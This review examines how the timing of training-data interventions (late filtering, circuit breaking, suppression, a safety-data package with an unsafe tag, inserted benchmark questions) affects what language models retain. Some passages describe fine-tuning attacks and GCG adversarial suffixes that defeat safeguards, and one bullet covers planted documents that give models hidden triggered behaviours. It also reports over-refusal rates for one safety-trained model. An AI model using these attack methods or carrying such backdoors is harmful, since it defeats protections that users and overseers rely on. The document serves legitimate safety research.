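Training on an added document pushes the model's weights towards what it describes, but deleting a document has no direct effect on them. Filtering from scratch works because the model never learns the deleted facts. If the model already knows them, late filtering only stops it from training on them again, and it forgets them only to the extent that training on other text happens to overwrite them.

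Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, describe a toy model in which the fading can be calculated exactly. The model has a single weight θ, which starts at zero, and its output is just θ. One unwanted example has a label Y that is either +1 or −1. Every other example is safe and has the label 0. The loss is ½(θ − label)², and each training step moves θ a fraction η of the way towards the current label. If k safe steps follow the unwanted example, the weight ends at

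θ = η(1 − η)^k × Y

With η = 0.1 and 50 safe steps, θ is about ±0.0005. The output is so close to zero that a test of the model's behaviour would find almost nothing, but the sign of θ still gives the label exactly, no matter how many safe steps follow.

Forgetting is probably harder to produce in real training than in the toy model. In the toy model, every safe example has the same input as the unwanted one and directly contradicts it, whereas a web page about gardening or tax law left after filtering has nothing to do with virology, so any forgetting has to come from changes to weights that the two subjects share.

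Rosati and colleagues also tested the effect of order in a language model with 160 million parameters. They kept the amount of training on a target task fixed and moved it earlier or later within other text. The later the model saw the target material, the less further training it tended to need to recover the task. A long stretch of training without the material therefore has some effect, and a late filter might achieve something if it ran for long enough. However, the biology suite's midtraining stage is only a tenth as long as the pretraining before it.

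This would also fit the very small effect of SlimPajama in Tan and colleagues' continued pretraining runs, though that dataset was a poor test of safety filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works durably against precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not against tendencies such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests, which need no particular knowledge. They tested this by attacking another team's 1.7-billion-parameter models, one of which had been trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was easier to mislead with prompts full of bad examples. The studies that apply the same intervention both from scratch and by continued training all concern behaviour, so their results may be a poor guide to how late filtering affects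 knowledge.

### Putting the removed text back

O'Brien and colleagues continued training the filtered models on the sensitive papers that the filter was meant to exclude, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as unfiltered models with safeguards added after training. This shows how well early filtering lasts when someone later adds the missing text. It doesn't test late filtering, so it isn't a continued-training counterpart to filtering from scratch.

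Other studies have found that filtered models catch up much faster. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. Further training on the removed families restored almost all of the lost performance, for about $80 in the case of the largest model. Marosi and Antal trained chess models without any examples of responses to check, then trained them on the withheld examples. These models needed less than 1% of the tokens a new model would have needed to reach the same level, or 3% to 7.5% counting a short warm-up.

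Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering medical text becomes more effective in larger models. Their largest filtered models did as poorly at medicine as if they had been trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. But according to Marosi and Antal, fine-tuning those models on medical text closed the gap with less than 0.2% of the original number of tokens.

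Some of this disagreement probably comes from the measurements. In several of these studies, a model counts as recovered once it predicts text on the removed topic as well as an unfiltered model does. A model can make much of that improvement by learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers. The biology questions test specific facts, so a model can't answer them from style alone. The choice of attack also affects the results, and Rosati and colleagues argue that the biology models' apparent resistance depends on how their weights are represented as well as on what they have learned.

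Relearning this fast is a problem for a filter applied late in training. If a small amount of text can teach a topic to a model that has never trained on it, a similar amount should be more than enough to refresh a model that already knows it. The word list missed about 2% of the relevant documents in its test set. Such misses did little harm in models trained from scratch, but they might be enough to help a model retain what it already knows.

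### Safeguards added to an unfiltered model

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to suppress the knowledge after unfiltered training, using a method called circuit breaking. It trains a small set of additional weights so that sensitive text produces internal activity unrelated to what it produced before, while harmless text produces the same activity as before. With circuit breaking, the unfiltered model scored 29.5% on multiple choice and 29.1% on cloze. A version that also trained against deliberate disturbances to the model's internal activity scored 27.4% and 24.4%. By these scores alone, the second version was at least as good as filtering from scratch, while plain circuit breaking did better than filtering on multiple choice but somewhat worse on cloze.

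The team then trained the models further on WikiText, a collection of unrelated Wikipedia articles. The safeguards quickly wore off and the biology scores rose, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The knowledge had evidently stayed in the unfiltered model's weights, and ordinary training was enough to expose it again. Circuit breaking is not filtering, so this isn't the missing arm either. Still, a low score right after a late intervention is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, so anyone who trains the missing model should test it again after some harmless further training.

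In the same experiment, O'Brien and colleagues also trained the plain unfiltered model on this Wikipedia text for up to about 12,000 steps. This is the closest the suite comes to continued training on cleaner text. They plot the model's scores but don't discuss them. The run would be a poor substitute for late filtering because they didn't filter the Wikipedia text for biology and had no matching run on unfiltered web pages.

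### Active suppression at different times

The closest experiment on timing uses a much more forceful intervention. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and used some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting those documents. Their models had up to about 1 billion parameters.

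An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring the largest model's predictions up to the level of an unfiltered model. After filtering alone, 100,000 tokens were enough. A standard unlearning method, applied to the filtered model after pretraining with the same number of medical tokens, raised the requirement only to about 150,000.

Glarou and Jaggi also started the suppression after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. Unlike most studies of timing, theirs kept the amount of suppression roughly constant, by spacing the same number of suppression steps more closely in the later runs. Later starts made the models harder to retrain, but this advantage shrank as the models got larger. At 521 million parameters, a model with suppression from the start had about 85% as much resistance to retraining as one with suppression from 60%, with less damage to its knowledge of biology and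 other subjects.

A late start can therefore work well when the intervention adds a training signal against the unwanted knowledge rather than only withholding text. But the models had trained on filtered text before the suppression began, so they had far less to unlearn than an ordinary model. Suppression that starts 60% of the way through pretraining also continues for the remaining 40%. The experiment doesn't show what a short period of suppression, let alone filtering, would do to a model that had learned medicine in full.

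### Misleading documents in midtraining

An added signal can also fail. O'Brien and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write two false versions of the sensitive papers. One was meant to look plausible to a non-expert, and the other replaced the science with garbled school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the midtraining text of filtered models, hoping that wrong beliefs would make the correct facts harder to learn later.

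The documents slightly slowed later learning on the multiple-choice questions but brought no clear benefit over filtering alone. On other measures, they often raised the biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that so much biology-related text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced scattered errors instead of a consistent false picture. By contrast, the documents that Tice and colleagues added late in training had thousands of variations on each situation, all pointing to the same choice.

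## Starting a package of safety data at different points in training

Glarou and Jaggi began their suppression after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. Sam and colleagues used the same three starting points to introduce a package of synthetic text meant to teach a model how to handle harmful material. Each of their models has 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. A fourth run, which they label 100%, trained on safe text throughout and never received the package.

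The best time to start the package depended on how the team generated text from the finished model. With ordinary sampling, the models that started the package 20% or 60% of the way through training were often the safest. With SafeBeam, a decoding method that relies on one part of the package, starting at 0% was best in most tests. Neither result applies directly to continued training from someone else's downloaded checkpoint, because the late-start models had trained only on safe text before the package began.

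### What the package contains

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, created the package. The two teams overlap. They scored web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, using both a 7-billion-parameter language model and a smaller classifier, and kept the higher of the two scores. This catches more harmful text, but it also flags some harmless text. What happened next depended on the score:

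- Text with a score of 0 stayed as it was.
- An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and explain the harm. For example, a web page with a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
- Text with a score of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons. The team then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, which they call moral education.

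The last component is a tag, a special token that marks unsafe text. The team inserted it into each unsafe passage at random positions amounting to 5% of the passage's length. They never inserted it into safe text. Korbak and colleagues had put their labels directly in front of each segment. Random placement is less precise, and Li and colleagues point out that the tag can appear before the unsafe words it is meant to mark.

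Maini and colleagues trained models on progressively larger parts of the package to measure each component's contribution. They then gave every model the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, and fine-tuned it on GSM8K's maths problems. These problems contain nothing harmful, but this kind of fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals. The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful requests that the model complied with after this fine-tuning.

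| Pretraining text | Attack success after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Score 0 only | 43.8% |
| Score 0 and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

Removing the unsafe text without replacing it made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues think the model failed to learn how to respond to unsafe requests because it had never encountered anything like them. That is plausible, but the difference is only five points and could be normal variation between training runs. The fall from 43.8% to 20.0% is much harder to attribute to chance.

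With the tag added, the rate was 8.4%, and the fall from 38.8% to 8.4% is the main result in the conference version. The average score on nine tests of general ability was almost the same for ordinary text (42.8%) and the package without the tag (42.9%), although the GSM8K score fell from 7.0% to 4.7%.

### How SafeBeam uses the tag

In the ordinary sampling that Sam and colleagues used, the program picks each token at random from the ten most probable ones, in proportion to their probabilities. SafeBeam instead develops ten partial responses, called beams, in parallel. At each step, it does the following:

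1. Extend every beam with several possible next tokens, which gives a larger set of candidates.
2. For each candidate y, compute P(tag | y), the model's probability that the next token would be the tag.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest probability of the tag.
4. From the rest, keep the ten with the highest total log-probability as text.

The program never has to print the tag. It uses the tag's probability as a warning that a response is heading somewhere unsafe.

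SafeBeam always discards the more suspicious half of the candidates, even if all of them are harmless, and keeps the other half, even if all of them are harmful. It also depends on how well the model has learned to connect the tag with unsafe text. A model that has trained on tagged text for longer should therefore have an advantage under SafeBeam, whether or not it is safer in other ways.

Li and colleagues tested the model released by Maini and colleagues against a more hostile attack, fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Attack success rose above 75% with standard decoding and was still above 60% with SafeBeam. The tag seems to offer some protection against accidental damage from maths training, but not much against deliberate attempts to remove the safeguards.

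### The effect of the starting point

Sam and colleagues tested the models at three stages: as base models, after instruction tuning, and after one pass over the GSM8K training problems. For the base models, they turned harmful requests into unfinished passages for the model to continue. They also tested adversarial suffixes using GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). This algorithm adds a meaningless string to the end of a harmful request and replaces the string's tokens over 500 rounds to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure".

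The paper plots the attack success rates but doesn't give the numbers, so the ranking of the starting points is easier to report than the size of the gaps between them.

| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths fine-tuning | Around 20%, with conflicting descriptions | 0% |
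| Adversarial suffixes | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The base model without the package was the least safe under ordinary sampling, consistent with the earlier finding that safe text alone is not enough. After instruction tuning, the models given the package starting at 20% or 60% of training were also safer than the one without it.

Sam and colleagues describe the results of the maths fine-tuning under ordinary sampling differently in different parts of the paper. In the abstract, they say the benefits are clearest after this fine-tuning and recommend a start between 20% and 60%. In the results section, the best start is roughly 20%. In the caption of the relevant chart, it is 0% or 20%, and the conclusion also favours these earlier starts. Only 20% appears in every version, so it is reasonable to believe that a start at 20% did well. However, the text is inconsistent about whether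 0% or 60% came next, which matters most to a researcher interested in late interventions.

The ambiguity has already affected how others cite the work. Minder and colleagues list it among the evidence that earlier safety interventions produce more robust models. That claim fits the paper's SafeBeam results and conclusion, but not the abstract's advice for ordinary sampling.

The results for adversarial suffixes are also odd. With SafeBeam, the model that started at 0% resisted the suffixes noticeably less well than the models that started at 20% or 60%, even though it had the most training with the tag. Sam and colleagues call this surprising. A suffix that raises the chance of a "Sure" might also disturb the probability of the tag, but that wouldn't explain why this model was affected more. This could be a real weakness of early starts or a peculiarity of one model.

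Some or all of the differences in the table may be due to chance. The team averaged five responses per request, which reduces the randomness of sampling but not the variation between training runs, and they don't report repeating the pretraining. If the three starting points were equally good, one of the two later starts would still come out safest two times in three, and both would beat the start at 0% one time in three. The agreement between the base and later stages is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models tested at each stage come from the same pretraining runs.

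### Safe and unsafe text inside the model

Sam and colleagues also recorded the numbers in each model's last layer after it processed a passage, and trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, to tell safe passages from unsafe ones from these numbers. They trained each probe on 500 passages of each kind. A probe's score, called the AUC, is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen unsafe passage as more unsafe than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

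Earlier starts gave higher scores, especially when the package included the tag. Sam and colleagues take this as support for the SafeBeam results, since a model that separates the two kinds of text more cleanly should be easier to steer. The direction of the effect makes sense, but the base models' scores all fall between about 0.78 and 0.82, so the start time changed the score by a few hundredths at most. Scores in the first and middle layers were lower, mostly between 0.6 and 0.7, but followed a similar pattern.

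The error bands on these charts appear to come from training the probe five times on the same model. They show that the probe's measurements are stable, but not that another pretraining run would give the same order.

Cleaner separation of safe and unsafe text didn't make a model safer under ordinary sampling, where introducing the safety data in the middle of training often worked better. A model can represent the difference between safe and unsafe text without using it to decide what to write. SafeBeam uses that information to choose tokens, which may be why an early start helps with SafeBeam but not with ordinary sampling.

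### Refusing harmless requests

A model can lower its attack success rate by refusing almost everything, so the team also counted refusals of harmless requests. Starting the safety data earlier slightly reduced these refusals under ordinary sampling. It slightly increased them under SafeBeam, but the answers the models did give were more helpful. Neither change was large enough to alter the safety ranking much.

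The package as a whole may contribute more to over-refusal than the choice of when to start it. When Minder and colleagues tested the model released by Maini and colleagues, it refused 33.2% of harmless prompts. They then applied their own post-training to its base model, and the rate fell to 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. Much of the over-refusal therefore came from the original instruction tuning, and some of the apparent safety probably did too.

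### A later start also means less safety data

The three runs that received the package received different doses. The package was in the mix for all 600 billion tokens in the run that introduced it at 0% of training, the last 480 billion in the run that introduced it at 20%, and the last 240 billion in the run that introduced it at 60%. Only part of that text was synthetic, but if the mix stayed constant, the amounts of synthetic text differed in the same proportions. Dose and timing therefore vary together, as they did in the study by Korbak and colleagues.

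Sam and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the effects don't rise steadily with the dose. The reply works for the results under ordinary sampling. If only dose mattered and more always helped, the model that started at 0% should have been the safest, and it often wasn't. Unless the differences are noise, the models that got less of the package must have had some other advantage. If a larger dose helps, the benefit of training on plain safe text first must be even larger than the results suggest, because it also made up for the smaller dose.

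The reply is much weaker for SafeBeam. The model that started at 0% got the tag earliest and in the largest dose, and it did best in all but one of the tests. Either timing or dose could explain that result, and these runs can't separate them. A fourth run could, if it started at 60% with the synthetic and tagged text two and a half times as concentrated, so that it finished with the same amount of the package as the model that started at 0%.

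The comparison does avoid a problem that affects several of the other studies. Sam and colleagues list the same pretraining settings for all their runs, and they changed the data within a run, apparently without restarting the learning rate. Their late models therefore didn't have to learn at a rate many times lower than the early ones, whereas those in the study by Tan and colleagues did.

Even the latest start leaves 40% of training for the package, though. That phase is 240 billion tokens long, 240 times the length of the continued run in the study by Tice and colleagues. The results show that a developer can wait until well into pretraining to add the package, but they provide almost no evidence about adding it in a short run at the end.

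### Starting from safe text or from ordinary text

This is a near-pair because none of the late-start models went through the ordinary phase that defines a continued-training arm. A released checkpoint has usually trained on insults, scams and instructions for crimes, so a late intervention has to compete with whatever the model learned from them.

That difference could explain why the results disagree with those of Korbak and colleagues, who suspected that late starts did worse because the models had bad behaviour to unlearn. The models here had little to unlearn, and a late start did no obvious harm under ordinary sampling. But the studies differ in too many other ways for this explanation to be certain. The smallest dose here was more than 70 times the largest in the earlier study, so the effect of the package may have levelled off long before 240 billion tokens. Conditional training also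 relies on a label when it generates text, which makes it more like SafeBeam than ordinary sampling, and an early start usually did help with SafeBeam.

The safe-only run is also the natural control for all three starting points, and this choice of control affects how effective the package appears. In the earlier ablation by Maini and colleagues, the package without the tag lowered attack success by 23.8 points compared with safe-only text (43.8% to 20.0%), but by 18.8 points compared with ordinary text (38.8% to 20.0%). The measured effect is therefore about a quarter larger with the safe-only control. The "ordinary" text was itself mostly educational web pages that had passed a quality filter, so a checkpoint trained on the wider web could behave differently from both.

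Maini and colleagues tried one late intervention on a model with ordinary pretraining, introducing the tag only during instruction tuning. After the maths fine-tuning, attack success was about 30% for this model and about 8% for the model that had the tag in pretraining. They conclude that unsafe behaviour persists once a model has learned it. However, the model with the tag in pretraining also had the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral education, and the other model had none of these.

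It is fairer to compare each model with a version without the tag. Late tagging lowered the rate from 38.8% to about 30%, or by 8.8 percentage points (23%). Tagging in pretraining lowered it from 20.0% to 8.4%, or by 11.6 percentage points (58%). The effect of late tagging was therefore about three-quarters as large in percentage points, but much smaller proportionally. These comparisons are rough because the tagged models may have used SafeBeam while the others didn't, and because instruction tuning contains far less text than pretraining. They still suggest that late tagging is weaker, but by less than a direct comparison of 30% with 8% implies.

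The first-person comments that Minder and colleagues added are a different intervention, but a better test of the starting checkpoint. Late comments protected against jailbreaks as well as early ones did, even though 5.5% of the tokens in that model's ordinary pretraining came from documents that the classifier from Maini and colleagues rated as harmful. So starting from ordinary pretraining doesn't necessarily make a late intervention less effective at getting a model to refuse harmful requests.

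Minder and colleagues also trained their finished models further on 60,000 harmless chemistry examples, much as Sam and colleagues had done with maths. On one set of direct harmful requests, attack success rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the models with comments from the start were not clearly better protected. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training brought the rate back to about 2% for every model. If that holds for the package too, a developer worried that harmless fine-tuning will weaken safety might gain more from replaying a little safety data than from choosing when in training to start the package.

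Adding the package to an ordinary checkpoint at 60% of training would complete the pair. Sam and colleagues used 32 H100s for six to seven days per run, or about 5,000 GPU-hours, so the remaining 40% would take about 2,000 GPU-hours. That would cost about $3,500 at the price Tice and colleagues paid, and a control that continues on ordinary text would cost about another $3,500.

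## Inserting benchmark questions and planted triggers

Some researchers have studied much smaller changes than Sam and colleagues' safety package, inserting text that makes up 1% of the training data or far less. They add test questions, to imitate benchmarks that leak onto the web, or documents that teach a model a hidden behaviour. Neither is a safety measure, but the researchers know exactly how many copies they inserted and when, so their experiments are good evidence on how long the effects of a change to the training text last.

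### Leaked questions in models trained from scratch

Bordt and colleagues trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on educational web text. They inserted questions from seven standard benchmarks into that text, with their correct answers. They divided the questions into groups with the same mix of benchmarks. One group of 10,000 questions never appeared in the training text, and questions in the other groups each appeared 4, 12, 36 or 144 times at random positions, depending on the group. (Some of the paper's tables give 32 instead of 36.) The effect of insertion is the difference in accuracy between the inserted questions and the held-out ones.

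This design needs no second training run, because a single model provides both the treatment and the control. It works only if learning one question doesn't help the model answer another. All of the benchmarks contained near-duplicates, so the team removed them, which left about 44,000 questions. They then tested whether learning the inserted questions still helped with the held-out ones. A model that scored over 97% on its inserted questions scored 42.2% on the held-out ones, compared with 41.9% for a model with no inserted questions.

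The team measure training length in Chinchillas, a unit named after a 2022 model whose developers recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter. One Chinchilla is 2.5 billion tokens for the smallest model here and 32 billion for the largest. Recent models train for much longer. OLMo-7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, trained for 17.5 Chinchillas.

The table shows accuracy after exactly one Chinchilla, with the insertions spread over the whole run.

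| Parameters | Held-out questions | Gain from 4 copies | Gain from 12 copies | Gain from 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 5.9 points | 14.7 points | 54.2 points |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 11.0 points | 25.2 points | 50.8 points |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 15.6 points | 32.1 points | 46.9 points |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 15.6 points | 30.3 points | 43.3 points |

With 144 copies, every model answered 95% or 96% of the inserted questions correctly. The gain at this number of copies is smaller for larger models only because they did better on the held-out questions.

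Larger models learn more from the same number of copies. When all the models trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies gave the smallest a 5-point advantage and the largest a 20-point advantage. The advantage shrinks with longer training. Twelve copies gave the smallest model an 18-point advantage after two Chinchillas, but no measurable advantage after fifteen. Bordt and colleagues describe this decline as steady, but the same model's advantage was smaller after one Chinchilla, at 14.7 points, than after two.

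This decline may occur because the inserted questions are too diluted to learn in a longer run, or because the model learns them and then forgets them. To tell which, the team inserted all the copies between the first and second Chinchilla of a 124-million-parameter run and then continued with clean text. After one more Chinchilla, the model still did better on the inserted questions, regardless of how many copies it had seen. After five, the advantage had disappeared, which suggests forgetting.

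The effect of the insertion disappeared completely only when the model was then trained on new clean text. When the team instead repeated the same 100 million clean tokens, the effect stopped shrinking before it reached zero. A continued run that makes many passes over a small dataset may therefore preserve more of what a model learned earlier than an equally long run on fresh text.

### The same forgetting from OLMo checkpoints

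Bordt and colleagues could not afford to train large models from scratch, so they tested whether forgetting occurs at larger scale by continuing to train two OLMo checkpoints. They inserted four copies of each of four complete benchmarks, then resumed training on the ordinary text.

Inserting the benchmarks raised OLMo-7B's accuracy on them by an average of 17 percentage points. The model lost 87% of that gain after 25,000 steps of clean training, which is 13% of the steps left in the original run. Accuracy on two of the benchmarks was no longer significantly above its starting level, and accuracy on the other two was about 2 points above it. OLMo-1B gained 15 points and lost 96% of that gain in about 3,500 steps.

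The continued-training experiment therefore reproduced the main finding, that a model forgets inserted questions when it trains on enough new text. It also reproduced the effect of model size. OLMo-7B has 5.9 times as many parameters as OLMo-1B, and when the team stretched the smaller model's forgetting curve by a factor of 5.9, it nearly matched the larger model's. This fits the from-scratch results, in which larger models retained more of the questions and models forgot more of them with longer training.

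The two experiments differ in almost everything else.

| | From scratch | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 1.2 billion and 6.9 billion |
| Training text | Educational web pages | OLMo's own broader mix |
| Training before the insertion | 1 Chinchilla | Roughly 65 and 9 Chinchillas |
| Copies of each question | 4 to 144 | 4 |
| Timing of the copies | Spread over one Chinchilla | All at one point in training |
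| Baseline | Held-out questions | The model's accuracy before the insertion |

The table leaves out the larger models trained from scratch because the forgetting experiment used only the smallest one. The experiments differ in so many ways that the share of the from-scratch effect reproduced by continued training would mean little. The 15 points that OLMo-1B gained are close to the 15.6 points that four copies gave the 1.6-billion-parameter model only by coincidence, since the first figure comes from immediately after the insertion and the second from the end of a full run.

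If both OLMo models trained on about 4 million tokens per step, OLMo-7B saw about three-quarters of a Chinchilla of clean text after the insertion and lost most of its gain in that time. The small model trained from scratch still had some advantage after a whole Chinchilla, but none after five. The gains therefore faded at speeds of the same order of magnitude in both arms, though this design can't support a more precise comparison. The baseline also makes OLMo-7B's remaining 2-point gain a little uncertain, since 25,000 steps of ordinary training could have improved its scores without the insertion.

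The continued-training experiment also required a lot of compute. The OLMo-7B run used four H100s for six weeks, or about 4,000 GPU-hours. Inserting the questions took a tiny fraction of that time, and nearly all the rest went to training the model further so that it would forget them.

### Weight decay as one cause of forgetting

Part of the forgetting follows from the arithmetic of training. Most language models train with an optimizer called AdamW, which does two things at each step. It shrinks every weight slightly towards zero, which is called weight decay, and then it moves the weights in the direction that the latest batch suggests. Write θ for the weights, γ for the learning rate, λ for the strength of the decay and g for the direction from the batch. After one step,

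θ₁ = (1 − γ₁λ)θ₀ − γ₁g₁

The second step shrinks everything that the first one left, including the first batch's contribution:

θ₂ = (1 − γ₂λ)(1 − γ₁λ)θ₀ − (1 − γ₂λ)γ₁g₁ − γ₂g₂

Continuing in this way to step T, Bordt and colleagues find that the final weights are a weighted sum of the starting weights and every update along the way:

θ_T = w(0,T)θ₀ − Σ w(t,T)γₜgₜ, where w(t,T) = (1 − γₜ₊₁λ)(1 − γₜ₊₂λ) … (1 − γ_Tλ)

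The factor w(t,T) is the fraction of the update at step t that survives to the end. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, each step multiplies it by 1 − 0.00003. Half of an update is gone after n steps, where

(1 − 0.00003)ⁿ = ½, so n ≈ 0.693 / 0.00003 ≈ 23,100

After about 153,500 steps, only 1% is left. A learning rate ten times lower makes both times ten times longer, because the decay depends on the learning rate as well as λ.

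Real forgetting is faster than weight decay alone would cause. At these settings, weight decay would leave 47% of an update after 25,000 steps, but OLMo-7B kept 13% of its gain in accuracy. After 3,500 steps, weight decay would leave 90%, but OLMo-1B kept 4%. These comparisons are loose because accuracy need not fall in proportion to the update. A model could lose half of what it learned about a question and get the answer wrong every time.

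The team therefore tested the relationship by continuing to train the contaminated 124-million-parameter model at four strengths of weight decay. Stronger decay made the model forget faster. At every strength, the measured effect (here a difference in loss, not accuracy) disappeared sooner than the formula predicted. When the team repeated the forgetting experiment without weight decay, the model still forgot most of the questions, though somewhat more slowly, so training on new batches evidently also overwrites old learning.

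The formula needs only the learning-rate schedule and the decay strength, so the team applied it to models too expensive to experiment on. It suggests that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had forgotten the data from the first 40% of the run, and Meta's Llama 3 405B had forgotten the data from the first 10%. "Forgotten" here means that the early updates contribute almost nothing directly to the final weights. They still affected every later update, because each update starts from the weights that earlier ones produced. A model also keeps what it continues to learn from later text, such as English grammar.

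### The last text usually counts most, but not the very last

Text inserted near the end of training is less likely to be forgotten by the time training finishes, so it should have more influence than the same text inserted early. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, with book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts inserted into the data. When the insertions were only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them, but when they were only in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model that had the same texts spread over the whole run.

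Bordt and colleagues, by contrast, found that models trained from scratch remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly over training, even better than when most copies fell near the end. But they placed the copies at random and sorted the questions afterwards by where the copies landed, so few questions would have had all of their copies in the last quarter. Wei and colleagues controlled the timing, so their result is the better guide to a deliberate late insertion. It also fits the larger effect that late documents had on the base models of Tice and colleagues.

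The advantage of recent data is limited because the learning rate usually falls towards the end of training. The formula multiplies the update at step t by both w(t,T) and the learning rate at that step to get its contribution to the final weights. When the learning rate is almost zero, the update is preserved in full but is very small.

Meta trained two Llama 3 models on practice maths problems at the very end of pretraining. The 8-billion-parameter model improved greatly on the matching test, but the 405-billion-parameter model did not improve, probably because its learning rate was too low by then. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) point out in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* that the larger model's learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero over the last 40 million tokens. With 16 million tokens per batch, that is about three steps,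 each far too small to teach the model anything. The result therefore may not mean that large models don't benefit from such data.

Bergsma and colleagues measured a finished model's loss on each batch it trained on, in order, to find out where in a run text has the most influence. The loss is lowest on the batches the model retained best. They then trained ten copies of a 610-million-parameter model, each with the same code-heavy text in a different tenth of the run. The best place for the text was where this loss was lowest. When the learning rate dropped sharply after 70% of training, that place was before the drop.

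The weight-decay formula alone doesn't predict the position correctly. Suppose the learning rate falls in a straight line from 0.0003 to zero over 100,000 steps, with a decay strength of 0.1. The formula then gives the largest share to updates about 42% of the way through. In practice, the model retains later text better than this suggests, because the weights keep moving and early updates stop being useful. Bergsma and colleagues account for this with an extra factor:

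retention at time t ∝ √c(t) × tᵐ

Here c(t) is the update's share in the final weights according to the formula, t is the fraction of all training completed, and m is a number estimated from small models. Because t is close to zero early in a from-scratch run, the last factor greatly reduces the influence of early text.

They checked this by training two 3.9-billion-parameter models on the same data with the same learning rate, weight decay and batch size. One started from random weights, and the other from a checkpoint already trained on 900 billion tokens. The two models retained different parts of the data, much as the formula predicted. The continued run covered only about the last 2% of the model's total training, so t hardly changed during that run, and the learning rate and weight decay determined what the model kept.

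A document's position within a run therefore isn't comparable between the two arms. The first tenth is a poor place for text that should last when training from scratch, but may be a reasonable one in a continued run. In a similar continued run of 18 billion tokens, Bergsma and colleagues inserted 1.3 billion tokens of maths-heavy text either halfway through or at the end. Inserting it halfway worked better at all three learning rates they tried, although the differences were small. A researcher who puts an intervention into the last steps of a continued run, as the learning rate approaches zero, could easily underestimate its effect.

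Most of these results concern how well a model remembers particular text, which may not predict its behavior well. Wei and colleagues inserted questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, into the training data in a multiple-choice format, then tested the model on the same questions as sentences to complete. Accuracy on the sentence version fell as the number of inserted copies rose. Another model, trained on paraphrased questions from the academic test MMLU, couldn't answer the originals. An intervention meant to change a model's general conduct has to affect more than its responses to the inserted text, and its effects may fade at a different speed than memory of that text.

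### Ten experiments in one training run

Bordt and Pawelczyk ran their ten experiments in a single retraining of OLMo-2-1B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Together the experiments changed 1.8% of the tokens. The run took 15 days on eight H100s, or about 2,900 GPU-hours. The control was the original OLMo-2-1B, which started from the same weights and was trained on the same batches in the same order, except for the experiments' changes.

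The ten experiments hardly changed the model overall. It scored 55.2% on 10,000 held-out benchmark questions, and the control scored 55.5%.

Five of the experiments repeated earlier work by other groups or by Bordt himself, and all five gave the expected result:

- Inserted test questions raised accuracy more with more copies, and the model forgot much of the effect.
- Rare tokens added to a conversation made it easier to detect that the model had trained on that conversation than random tokens did.
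- The model completed well over half of 1,000 sequences word for word, although the team had removed every exact copy of them from its training text.
- Planted documents gave the model hidden behaviours that appeared only with a trigger.
- The loss on a single batch dropped sharply after the model trained on it, then drifted back up towards the loss of a model that had never trained on that batch.

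Bordt and Pawelczyk aimed to confirm the conclusions of the earlier studies rather than their exact numbers. After seven Chinchillas, four copies of a test question raised accuracy by about one point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. Both effects were smaller than in the earlier models at eight Chinchillas.

They also repeated the forgetting test, inserting the questions between the first and second Chinchilla. The effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after five more Chinchillas. They say the earlier study found the same, but that study's text says the model had completely forgotten the questions by then, and its abstract claims that training beyond five Chinchillas can erase even 144 copies. It is probably safer to conclude that moderate contamination disappears and very heavy contamination may leave a small trace.

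A lasting effect can require a lot of repetition, as one of the new experiments shows. The team wrote thousands of paraphrases of four texts about invented people and places. Every 1,000 steps, a program tested how well the model recalled the facts and adjusted the number of paraphrases for the next stretch of training. The program inserted 26 million tokens in total, and by the end the model answered 25% of the questions about the texts correctly. The team had chosen the target level of recall beforehand, using short runs of continued training.

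### Continued training as a check for interference

Bordt and Pawelczyk used short runs of continued training to check whether the experiments affected one another's results, because training from scratch once per experiment would have used the compute that the method is meant to save. They trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B for 100 steps with about 1% of the text replaced by data from one experiment, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each of the other experiments, and a final run included the data from all of them.

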